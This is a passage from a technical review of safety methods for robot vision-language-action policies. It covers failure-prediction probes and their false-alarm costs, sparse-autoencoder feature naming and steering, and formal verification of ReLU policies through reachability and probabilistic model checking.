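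To estimate the point of no return, Rogers and colleagues restored the simulator to saved moments in the failed runs and let OpenVLA try again four times from each. They added randomness to its choice of actions because it would otherwise have repeated the original failure. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment after which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. With four attempts per moment, this means that none succeeds.

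The classifier on sparse features had an AUROC of 0.81 over all test steps and 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79) on steps before the point of no return. On those earlier steps, a classifier on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.65 (0.57 to 0.74), so the sparse features have no clear advantage. This comparison is based on 25 failures.

Even the AUROC of 0.71 may depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Scoring each run only by its task's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs. This is not strictly comparable with 0.71, because the two figures cover different sets of runs. But first-layer activations are still close to the camera image, so a classifier could easily use them to tell a stove from a bookshelf. Testing each task separately would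 show whether the classifier detects anything beyond the task.

The estimated point of no return is also rough. If the policy has a one-in-four chance of success from some state, four attempts will all fail about 32% of the time. Restarted runs get only the time left in the episode, so late ones can fail because time runs out. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 from the AUROC comparison. In one run, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave and the added randomness occasionally shook it free, which made the state look more recoverable than it was for the original policy.

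The estimate is of what OpenVLA could still do, so it shows the boundary of that policy's feasible set, not of the safe set. A person who took over later might still rescue the task.

### What the alarms would cost

Rogers and colleagues' method raises an alarm when the predicted chance of failure reaches a threshold twice in a row. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, but it also catches fewer failures in time and gives less warning.

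| Threshold | Failures caught before the point of no return | Successful runs with a false alarm | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

About half of these runs failed, but a robot in regular use should fail much less often. Suppose it fails in 50 of 1,000 episodes, or 5%. With the threshold at 0.9, the detector catches about 16 of the 50 failures in time and interrupts 133 of the 950 successful episodes. Leaving aside alarms that come too late, only about one alarm in nine is useful. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches 44 failures and interrupts 608 successful episodes.

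At the 0.9 threshold's detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 14% to about 1.7% for half the alarms to be useful. A test with 44 successful runs is too small to measure a rate that low, since one false alarm among them is a rate of 2.3%. The calculation assumes that a more reliable policy fails in the same ways as this one, which may not be true.

False alarms matter less where an interruption does little harm. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a failure detector during simulated reinforcement learning to end runs that were probably going to fail. The policy reached the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. A false alarm in that setting only ends one practice run early, whereas on a factory floor it might stop a production line.

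### Measuring progress without failure data

Failures can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe on successful runs only. The probe estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Each step's label comes from its position in the recording, so a step halfway through gets 0.5. A monitor compares the probe's estimate with how much of the task remains at that point in an average successful run.

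If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the estimate at that step is that 0.8 of the task remains, the robot is behind by 0.3. An alarm sounds if this lag exceeds a threshold.

On six simulated tasks with the VLA π₀.₅, the largest lag in each run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.909. SAFE's best version scored 0.930, but it also trained on 300 failed runs. On tasks left out of training, the two were almost equal at 0.900 and 0.896.

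The clock could explain part of this result, because the schedule keeps moving after an average success would have finished. At step 300 in the example, the schedule is at −0.5. Even if the probe correctly estimates that nothing remains to be done, the lag is 0.5, which is larger than the lag of the robot that was in trouble at step 100. Any run that lasts long enough will set off the alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include a clock among the detectors they compared.

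Their results over time show more clearly how early the warnings come. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful episodes caused a false alarm, the progress probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway, and 64% by the end. The version of SAFE with a memory had caught 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points.

They also trained progress probes on PaliGemma, the vision-language model π₀.₅ was built from. PaliGemma had not been trained to output robot actions, but its probe still reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.93 for π₀.₅ in the same comparison. Training on actions seems to have helped, but most of the signal was available from a model that only interprets images and text. A monitor with a high score may therefore be detecting trouble in the scene and depend little on how the policy chooses its actions.

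On a real robot arm, progress probes separated states before and after a failure on unseen tasks with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for SAFE's best version. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported an average of 0.78 when they trained on all six tasks, although the six scores they list average 0.72. The score for pouring coffee beans was 0.26, worse than guessing. They suggest that a few spilled beans change the image, and hence the activations, too little to give a strong signal.

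### Are the actions enough?

A policy's actions can be observed without reading its activations, so a probe on activations is worth using only if it predicts failure better than the actions do. Many VLAs plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, then plan again. Huang and colleagues' detector, ActProbe, measures how much consecutive plans disagree where they overlap and how large the planned movements are. It also uses the time step and an encoding of the written instruction.

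Huang and colleagues compared detectors on the first quarter of each run, after training them on 50 episodes per task. On seen tasks, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.77 and the strongest version of SAFE had 0.76. On unseen tasks, the averages were 0.74 and 0.65. They attribute the difference to activations mixing the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour. A probe trained on only a few tasks can learn to rely on features of those scenes, whereas jerky or inconsistent movement may look similar across scenes.

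ActProbe also had some success on a policy it was not trained on, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.70. On a real humanoid robot, it classified 11 of 24 trials correctly, which is more than SAFE's 5 but still less than half.

Li and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from richer inputs. In a test of 1,248 episodes on two tasks, adding a camera-based monitor to one that used the robot's state and actions raised the AUROC by 0.0035.

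In hardware tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, however, activations predicted failure better than actions. On unseen tasks, the progress probe scored 0.81, while two detectors based only on actions scored 0.59 and 0.46. But those two detectors use fixed formulas, whereas ActProbe learns from failed runs, and neither study tested the other's detector, so it is still unclear whether activations are better than actions. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the two, measuring how far the last-layer activations are from those in the training data and how consistent successive plans are.

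Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, trained five copies of a policy from different random starting points and used disagreement between their actions as a warning of failure. On 480 episodes of picking up candy, this signal had an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. It failed because the copies had learned from the same demonstrations and tended to choose the same wrong action. ActProbe compares a policy's current plan with its plan a moment earlier, so it can detect hesitation even when all five copies would share it.

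### Choosing a response

Predicting a failure accurately is not enough to avoid it. Ahmed and Begum also trained a barrier-style classifier on states and proposed actions. It detected unsafe cases with an AUROC of 0.987, but when they used it to correct the actions, only 6.9% of the corrections worked. A correction follows the slope of the classifier's score towards safer actions, and in 97.4% of unsafe cases the score was almost flat, so it gave little indication of which change would make the action safer.

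Their own method learns a value function based on the worst future moment, like So and colleagues' value function, and shapes it to slope towards the demonstrated actions. All its corrections counted as successful, though the test also used a value function to judge them, which may have favoured this method. But in real robot trials, with objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees, the policy succeeded 20% to 25% of the time on its own and every time with the corrections.

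A detector can also provide too little information to choose a response. Suppose one cart is about to hit a wall and should brake, while another is about to be hit from behind and should speed up. If the detector gives both a failure score of 0.9, no rule that uses only the score can choose correctly for both, even if the detector has never been wrong.

Li and Shen (2026) formalize this problem in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* by comparing the lowest average loss that any controller could achieve from a reading with the lowest achievable from the full situation. If the two are equal, the reading is sufficient for the decision. Otherwise, the difference is an information gap that neither more training nor a larger controller can close. They distinguish this gap from the losses caused by restricting the controller to simple rules and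 by fitting those rules badly, both of which better engineering can reduce.

The experiments concern language models, not robots. A controller receives two on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, along with the written policy on what is allowed, and chooses whether the model should help, refuse or ask for clarification. In one example, a legitimate request for support and a request to fabricate documents produce the same feature values. Human raters assigned a loss of 0 to helping with the legitimate request and 0.1 to refusing the fabrication request, so a controller with full information averages 0.05. A controller that receives only the feature values has to treat both requests alike, and its best choice is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125.

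Li and Shen picked that pair to illustrate the problem. Across the two sets of human-rated cases, the average gap was between 0.0345 and 0.1166 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the study's gaps disappeared when the controller had access to more features.

Checking situations in pairs can miss such a gap. For example, there might be three situations and three possible responses, with each situation ruling out a different response. Any two situations share a response that works, but no response works for all three. If all three produce the same reading, a controller can do no better than choose at random and be wrong a third of the time.

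A robot's alarm can also identify the kind of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains a probe to choose from a fixed list of failure types so that a supervisor can select a correction. By Li and Shen's criterion, the list is detailed enough only if all situations with the same label share a best response.

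## Can the features inside a policy be given names that hold?

A probe needs a label chosen in advance, such as failure within 15 steps. Another approach is to break a policy's activations into parts, then work out what each part represents. If one part became active only when the gripper was about to close, an engineer could name it, check the name on new runs, and perhaps write a safety rule that uses it. Researchers first tried this on networks small enough to examine one neuron at a time.

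### Decision trees for single neurons

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) studied policies for balancing a pendulum, steering a simulated car from camera images, and running with HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated robot. In the pendulum policies, the layer they examined usually had four neurons. They ran each policy, recorded every neuron's output, and trained a decision tree to predict that output from the state. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on the state. One path for a pendulum neuron covers states in which the pendulum turns clockwise faster than 0.44 radians per second and is at least 1.31 radians to one side of upright.

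A robot in use often cannot measure its full state, so they also trained a classifier to infer the conditions from a neuron's output. The classifier was unreliable. Even for neural circuit policies, the sparse networks whose neurons were easiest to interpret, only 47% to 60% of the inferred conditions were true of the actual state.

"Easiest to interpret" refers partly to disentanglement, the degree to which each neuron corresponds to a single strategy. One metric, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative neuron carries about a strategy than the second most informative one. Neural circuit policies had the largest gap on all three tasks. Ten people then used the extracted rules to guess which of two steering angles the driving policy would choose. They were right 65% of the time for neural circuit policies and 60% for the other networks, compared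 with 50% for random guessing.

One HalfCheetah neuron came close to being a danger signal. Its tree had a branch for a foot landing too early and another for the body starting to flip forward. When the flip branch was active, the robot earned more reward than usual on the next step (7.1 against 5.4), because a flip throws the body forward. Three steps later, it earned less (5.0 against 6.7).

A sensible rule can describe a neuron that the policy doesn't need. In the driving network, one neuron mostly followed the car's speed, and the car drove just as well without it. With a different neuron removed, the car could cover only 3% of the route.

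Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a layer with 128 neurons and found that it produced so many rules that a person had much more trouble following them. OpenVLA's layers have 4,096 coordinates, and the number of rules is only one of the obstacles there.

### Why neurons mix quantities

A policy can represent more quantities than a layer has neurons. It does this by giving each quantity a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three quantities:

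- gripper near the bowl: (1, 0)
- gripper about to close: (0, 1)
- bowl grasped: (0.6, 0.8)

When the robot grasps the bowl, the neurons output 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell whether the robot is holding the bowl or its gripper is just fairly near it.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers αᵢ, one per feature, most of them zero. Its decoder adds up the features' directions uᵢ in those amounts to produce a reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ, where b is a fixed offset. Training minimises

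L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first part of this loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activity, which pushes most of the numbers to zero.

With no offset, two descriptions reconstruct (0.6, 0.8) exactly. If λ = 0.1, "near the bowl" at 0.6 plus "about to close" at 0.8 has a loss of 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, while "bowl grasped" at 1 has a loss of 0.1. Training therefore favours "bowl grasped", which is correct if the robot is holding the bowl. But if the gripper is near the bowl at 0.6 and about to close at 0.8, the autoencoder will wrongly indicate a grasp. The method relies on such combinations being rare.

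Some versions drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest numbers, setting the rest to zero. Either way, training uses no labels, so a feature may not match anything people have a word for.

### Are most features memorised?

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained autoencoders on π₀.₅ and OpenVLA. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features and found that 95 matched a recognisable event or scene. But a feature can be easy to interpret but of little use, for example if it is active only in one kitchen from the training data. The researchers therefore divided features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised ones, which are tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow task.

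To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a classifier to four statistics. For the LIBERO benchmark, it computes

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ).

Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active, o is the average number of times it switches on in those episodes, a is its average peak activation, and ℓ is the fraction of the episode that each burst lasts.

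The classifier labelled 188 of 7,175 π₀.₅ features (2.6%) as general on LIBERO, and 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot recordings. For OpenVLA, it labelled 42 of 9,389 features (0.4%) as general. Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets than on the absolute numbers, and conclude that more varied training data leads to more general features.

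The formula is a good reason for that caution. Suppose a feature switches on once in every episode, peaks at 0.5 and lasts a tenth of the episode. The formula gives it a 43% probability of being general, so the classifier counts it as memorised even though it is active in every episode. If the same feature appears in only 2% of episodes, the probability falls to 11%. A feature that responded to imminent collisions in any scene would probably look like this, because collisions are rare. Swann and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of misclassification.

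*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics but divides the general features into reactive and predictive ones. Reactive features follow the current observation or phase of the task, while predictive features provide evidence about what comes next, for example by becoming active before a later phase begins. A safety constraint would benefit most from predictive features because it has to act before the failure.

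### A rule for choosing names

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues present MIND, a method that produced many more features that seem to generalise. They argue that Swann and colleagues' result depends on two choices. First, Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder. A token is one piece of the policy's input or output, such as an image patch or a word of the instruction. A π₀.₅ frame has more than 750 tokens, so averaging nearly erases a signal that appears on only one. Second, a person named each feature after looking at the episodes where it was most active, with no test on new episodes.

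MIND trains on every token separately and assigns names by a fixed procedure:

1. Before looking at any activations, the researchers write a list of concepts. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels each frame with the concepts that are true.
2. For each feature, they try four thresholds for counting it as active: any activity at all, or more than 10%, 20% or 30% of its maximum.
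3. For each concept and threshold, they compute precision, the share of the feature's active moments at which the concept is true, and recall, the share of the concept's moments at which the feature is active.
4. A name is allowed if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature was active at least 50 times. If several names are allowed, the one with the highest recall wins.
5. They test the name and threshold, unchanged, on held-out episodes. The name holds if it meets the same minimums there, with activity in at least five episodes and no more than half of it from any one episode.

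For example, suppose the gripper is about to close at 2,000 of the recorded moments. With the lowest threshold, a feature is active 1,500 times, 900 of them just before the gripper closes. Its precision is 0.6, which is too low for the name to hold. With the 20% threshold, the feature is active 400 times, 372 of them just before the gripper closes. Precision is 0.93 and recall is 0.19, so the feature can be named "gripper closing next".

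In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features per group of tasks kept a decision name when objects started in new positions, and 13 to 28 kept a state name. No single neuron passed this test, and neither did any feature from a copy of OpenVLA with untrained weights. The names also depended little on chance, since two autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared more than 80% of their named features.

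These results contradict those of Swann and colleagues less than they might seem to, because a dictionary can consist mostly of memorised features and still contain a few dozen reliable ones. The OpenVLA dictionary has 16,384 features, and at most 59 of them (0.4%) have names that hold, the same share that Swann and colleagues classified as general. Some of the rest may never be active, and others may be general but match nothing on the list of concepts. The difference is larger on π₀.₅, where MIND named 4,425 features, about 12% of the six dictionaries it used, although they cover only 31 concepts.

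Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) give some support to the criticism of averaging in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They replaced π₀.₅'s activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. When they averaged the 50 action tokens first, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance, so averaging had removed something the policy needed. Averaging made no such difference to another model, SmolVLA. But this experiment tests how well a reconstruction preserves behaviour, not how many features are general. The direct test would apply MIND's naming rule to an autoencoder trained on averaged tokens, and none of the four ablations in the MIND paper does this.

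### Does the policy act on the named features?

If a feature's name holds on new episodes, the feature predicts the named concept. To test whether the policy also acts on the feature, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues fixed one feature at 1.5 times its maximum while OpenVLA ran on a task that had not been used to choose the names. They counted the steps on which the arm moved in the named direction.

Fixing the named feature worked in 12 of 14 tests. In those 12, the arm moved in the named direction on 0% to 25% of steps without the intervention and on 92% to 100% with it. Other features fixed at the same multiple, and random directions of the same size, raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Both failures were tests of moving down. Fixing one feature raised the share of downward steps from about 35% to 68% in one group of tasks and to 54% in another. Adding together all the features named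 for moving down raised it to 100% in both groups.

The 14 tests cover only seven distinct movements, since several appear in more than one group of tasks. None covers a state concept, so it is still unclear whether OpenVLA acts on the feature named "bowl grasped".

On π₀.₅, the same intervention moved the arm the wrong way. Activating the feature named for moving in the +x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while activating random features gave 48%. Yet the feature predicted +x movement with a precision above 0.9. Ordinary probes trained on labelled examples had the same problem, since every activation direction that predicted a movement pointed slightly against the one that caused it. Another feature was left unnamed because its association with −x was too weak, but activating it pushed the arm towards +x on every step and reduced task success from 100%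 to zero.

This reading meets the first standard, prediction, but misleads anyone who assumes it also meets the second. Suppose a person stands on the +x side of the robot and an engineer tries to keep the arm away by suppressing the feature named "+x". On π₀.₅, that could move the arm towards the person.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) started from the robot's movements instead of a list of concepts. They approximated each trajectory with straight lines, using as few points as possible while staying close to the real path. These points tend to fall at events such as a grasp or release. The researchers grouped similar events using the camera images, the robot's state and the time, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed around each event. Then they set the top features to zero, one at a time,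 and measured how often the robot still succeeded.

| Feature set to zero | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π₀.₅ vision-language part, layer 11 | π₀.₅ action expert, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Changes at events | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| High average activity | 63.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Chosen at random | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

On OpenVLA, features that change at events matter more than features that are just highly active. π₀.₅ has two parts, one that processes images and text and an "action expert" that generates movements. Removing one feature from the image and text part had almost no effect, while removing a highly ranked one from the action expert stopped the robot from completing the task. Jin and colleagues interpret this failure as general sensitivity in the action expert, because removing features ranked by activity alone had the same effect.

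Smaller changes were more useful. Amplifying one action-expert feature by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still succeeded in all 30 trials. That feature came from the random comparison group, so the ranking had not identified it as important. Jin and colleagues can find features that affect behaviour, but they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. This is the reverse of the problem with MIND's "+x" feature.

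When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at OpenVLA's layer 16, the robot never completed a task, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 discrete values, so a small error can change which value it chooses, and the mistakes build up over many steps. Jin and colleagues avoided this by changing only the selected feature's contribution to the original activation. MIND's main OpenVLA dictionary leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, so anything the policy represents only in that fifth has no feature to name.

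### Objects or places?

A feature's name can also fit the test data and still be wrong. If the bowl is nearly always in the same place, a feature that represents that place may look exactly like one that represents the bowl.

Grant and colleagues recorded π₀.₅'s activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path from the original task. With a real robot arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 cm before replaying the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and picked up either the wrong block or nothing. They conclude that the activations represent movements to fixed positions in the workspace rather than a general idea of the task.

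The 99.6% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two layers of the action expert, layers 16 and 17, which left very little computation for adjusting to the new scene. The replay shows that activations near the output specify a particular movement, but earlier layers could still represent the object.

Other results support their concern more directly. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that correctly put a can of soup in a basket, but dropped it in the wrong place after they moved the basket five centimetres. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, completed 96% of one group of tasks with no instruction, apparently working from the scene alone. It completed 12% of another group, where the scene did not reveal the goal.

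MIND partly addresses this problem. It tested π₀.₅ with objects moved by up to 13 cm and turned by up to 45 degrees, and between 42 and 53 concepts per task still had a name that held. Features named for an object were also much more accurate than guessing from the object's usual place in the image. For the basket, precision was 0.92, compared with 0.09 for position alone.

### Detecting and explaining failures

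MIND uses its named features to monitor the robot. For each feature, it records whether the feature is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has been switching on and off. A classifier then estimates the chance that the run is failing.

On π₀.₅ in simulation, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the full activations. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues treat this as a tie. The monitor using named features had half the false alarm rate, 3% against 6%, but the test had 88 successful runs, so the difference is about two false alarms. Its typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, against 25 for the full-activation monitor, so it detects failures quickly but doesn't usually predict them.

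The results are weaker where the monitor has data from less of the failure. On LingBot-VLA, another policy, the researchers scored only the opening frames so that run length would not reveal which runs failed. The AUROC was 0.58 on one task and 0.72 on the other. On a real robot with π₀.₅, it was 0.70 for putting a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither result was clearly better than chance. Using the full activations did no better. The operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect. The best of several alternative versions of the monitor, all fixed in advance, caught 8 of 11 stove failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs.

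Named features should have the advantage of also explaining the alarm. In the basic version of MIND, the failure score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept. (The AUROC of 0.991 came from a tree-based classifier, whose score does not split this way.) A language model turns the largest contributions into a short explanation. In one run, the feature for closing the gripper was active but the one for being near the bowl was not, which suggests the policy closed the gripper too early.

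These explanations identified the correct type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. The main problem was the record rather than the language model, because the record lacked concepts that would distinguish one type of failure from another. A simple rule applied to the same record got only 16 right, and between 85% and 89% of the language model's statements about the grasp, placement and motion matched the record. For example, if a record lists "bowl grasped" but has no concept for slipping, a bowl that slipped looks the same as one that the robot deliberately put down.

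### Quantities that do not fit one feature

Names like "gripper closing next" suit features that are either on or off. Position, speed and stopping distance vary continuously, and an autoencoder may split each of them across many features. For the braking cart, one feature might be active when the spare stopping distance is between 0 and 1 m, another when it is between 1 and 2 m, and so on. Each feature could have an accurate name, but a barrier function needs the distance itself.

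*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests a block-sparse featurizer, which keeps these pieces together by replacing each feature's single number with a small group of numbers, usually three, that switch on and off at the same time. The size of the group's activity shows how strongly the feature is present, and the individual values show where it lies on a curve or surface. One group can therefore represent a quantity such as the position of the robot's hand.

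The researchers trained this method and an ordinary sparse autoencoder on 52 million activations from MolmoAct2, a robot policy, without averaging the tokens. They then looked for the fewest features they could change to make the robot reach for a different object than the one in the instruction. They chose the features using some scenes and tested them on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. A score of 100% means changing the features redirected the robot as strongly as replacing the full activations.

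| What the researchers changed | Groups needed | Effect | Single features needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name in the instruction | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| The camera image | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| The target position, near the output | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

The groups give a person fewer things to interpret, but they do not always control the robot better. They also contain more numbers, about 6.5 for the object's name (2.2 groups of three) compared with 3.5 for the ordinary autoencoder. The stronger evidence for groups is that a single group predicted quantities such as hand position and task progress more accurately than a single ordinary feature, especially in the middle and later layers.

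### Is there a feature for "unsafe"?

None of these studies found a feature that reliably means "unsafe". MIND's names cover the gripper, contact with objects, stages of the task and directions of movement. Swann and colleagues highlight features for lining up a grasp, carrying an object and finishing a task. Jin and colleagues' events include approaching, grasping and releasing. Wang and colleagues' neuron for trips and flips comes closest, but it belongs to a small network that controls one simulated robot.

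*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* also describes a feature for recovering from failure. The researchers traced it to particular parts of the training recordings, and leaving out about 1.4% of the training tokens removed the behaviour. Tracing a feature this way helps show where a policy learned to recover, but a feature that is active during recovery may be a poor indicator of whether the robot is heading for a failure it can't recover from.

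Policies may represent danger even though no "unsafe" feature has been found. MIND can only find concepts on its list, which didn't include "can no longer avoid a collision". In a simulator, researchers could label such states by restarting from each one many times, as Rogers and colleagues did to estimate the point of no return, and then run the same naming test. But there may be too few examples, because policies trained on successful demonstrations encounter few collisions. A policy may also not learn to represent a danger that never affected its training.

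Engineers could instead write a rule that combines ordinary names, such as "do not close the gripper unless the feature for being near the bowl is active". Whether this works depends on recall, and MIND's minimum recall is only 5%. If the "near the bowl" feature had a recall of 40%, it would be inactive 60% of the time the gripper was near the bowl, so the rule would block about 60% of correct grasps. At the minimum recall, it would block 95%. Rules that act when a feature is active would instead fail to act when they should. If a feature for a hand in the robot's path had a recall of 5%, a rule that stopped the robot whenever the feature was active would miss 19 out of 20 moments when a hand was in the way. Combining several features for the same concept should help, but a name that is wrong up to one time in ten cannot support a proof that a rule holds in every state.

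Many decision names are also unnecessary for enforcing safety constraints. "Arm moving down next" describes the action the policy is about to output, which a safety filter can read directly. Names for what the policy has extracted from the camera image are more useful, such as whether the robot is holding the bowl or which parts of the image show the basket. To keep the arm away from the basket, an engineer could use the basket feature to locate the basket in the image, then estimate its distance and the arm's speed towards it. The safety filter would treat any part of the basket that the feature missed as free space.

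## What can be proved from the weights themselves?

A policy's weights determine its action for every input, so a proof can treat the network as a formula and cover a whole range of inputs at once, even if no one knows what the neurons represent. But the formula can be enormous, and it describes only the policy, not the rest of the control loop.

### A network made of linear pieces

Many networks are built from a unit called a ReLU, which computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), passing on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputting zero. Each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The weights divide the space of inputs into regions, with one such linear formula in each.

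Two units are enough for a braking policy for the cart:

b = ReLU(2v − g) − ReLU(2v − g − 5)

Here b is the braking rate, v the speed and g the gap. This policy has three regions:

- If g is at least 2v, both units are off and the cart coasts.
- If g is between 2v − 5 and 2v, only the first unit is on, and b = 2v − g.
- If g is at most 2v − 5, both units are on, and b = (2v − g) − (2v − g − 5) = 5, which is full braking.

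At 10 m/s, the cart starts braking 20 m from the wall and brakes fully from 15 m.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how hard the policy brakes when the gap is between 8 and 10 m and the speed is between 9 and 10 m/s. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first unit's output lies between 8 and 12, and the second's between 3 and 7. The braking rate is the first output minus the second, so it lies between 8 − 7 = 1 and 12 − 3 = 9.

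These bounds are correct but loose, because they combine outputs that never occur together. The first unit is at its lowest when g = 10 and v = 9, and the second is at its highest when g = 8 and v = 10. Looking at the regions shows that both units are on throughout this range of states, so the braking rate is always exactly 5.

Practical verifiers get much of this precision by keeping each unit's output as a linear expression in the inputs, so that shared terms cancel. This is harder when a unit might be on or off. If the gap can be as large as 15 m, the second unit's input z ranges from −2 to 7, and interval bounds now give a braking rate between −4 and 12. A linear method bounds the ReLU below by the line z and above by the line 7(z + 2)/9. This gives a rate between 3 and 5, which is the exact range.

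In a larger network, the gaps between such lines add up from layer to layer, and the bounds may become too loose to prove anything. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit on and one with it off. In the cart example, the "on" case gives a rate of 5, and the "off" case gives 2v − g, which is between 3 and 5. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. This combination of linear bounds and case-splitting is called branch and bound, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes it as the state of the art for checking networks in isolation.

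A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. For a cart policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, that is about 3 × 10³⁸, although many of them never occur. Good bounds let a verifier skip most patterns, but no known method is fast on every network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that the verification problem is NP-complete.

### From actions to outcomes

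The two-unit policy brakes fully from every state in the original range, and no policy could do better. But a cart 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s still hits it, because it needs 10 m to stop. The weights determine the action, but proving that the cart stops in time also requires knowing how strong the brakes are.

The policy also fails from some safe states. At 40 m and 20 m/s, full braking would stop the cart just in time, but 2v − g is zero, so the policy coasts. Finding this mistake requires comparing the weights with the stopping distance.

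To prove something about outcomes, a verifier has to analyze both the policy and the dynamics. It starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the policy could take there, and then bounds the states those actions could lead to. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each step. If none of these sets overlaps the failure states, the policy is safe from that starting set for the number of steps computed.

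Loose bounds do more harm here because each step starts from the result of the last. With the exact braking rate of 5, a cart that starts at 9 to 10 m/s is travelling at 8.5 to 9.5 m/s after a tenth of a second. With the interval bounds and braking limited to 5, the verifier can prove only that the speed is between 8.5 and 9.9 m/s, and the next step has to start from that wider range.

Storing each set as a box causes a similar problem. After the first step, the largest possible gap is 9.125 m. Only a cart that started at 9 m/s can have that gap, so its speed must now be 8.5 m/s. But a box stores the ranges of gap and speed separately, so it also contains a cart at 9.125 m and 9.5 m/s, which is impossible. Over many steps, such impossible states can spread until the box touches the wall. The result is then inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that never occur.

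### Exact probabilities in a finite model

If the system has a finite number of states, a verifier can follow each of them and doesn't need bounds. This is the approach of probabilistic model checking. The engineer writes a model that lists the states, the actions and the probability of each next state. Once the policy is fixed, every state has one action, so the probability p of eventually failing satisfies

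p(x) = Σ P(x′ | x, π(x)) p(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′, and p is 1 at every failure state and 0 wherever failure is impossible. A program called a model checker solves these equations.

Suppose a cart on an icy rail can be far from a wall or near it. In either position, braking stops the cart with probability 0.9. If the brakes slip in the far position, the cart slides to the near one, and if they slip there, it hits the wall. The probability of a crash is 0.1 from the near position and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from the far one. If a change to the network made the policy coast instead of brake in the far position, the probability of a crash from there would rise to 0.1.

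Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make such changes deliberately. Their method, VERINTER, works as follows:

1. Start from the initial state, compute the policy's action there, and add every state that the action could lead to. Repeat until no new states appear.
2. Use a model checker to compute the exact probability of a safety property.
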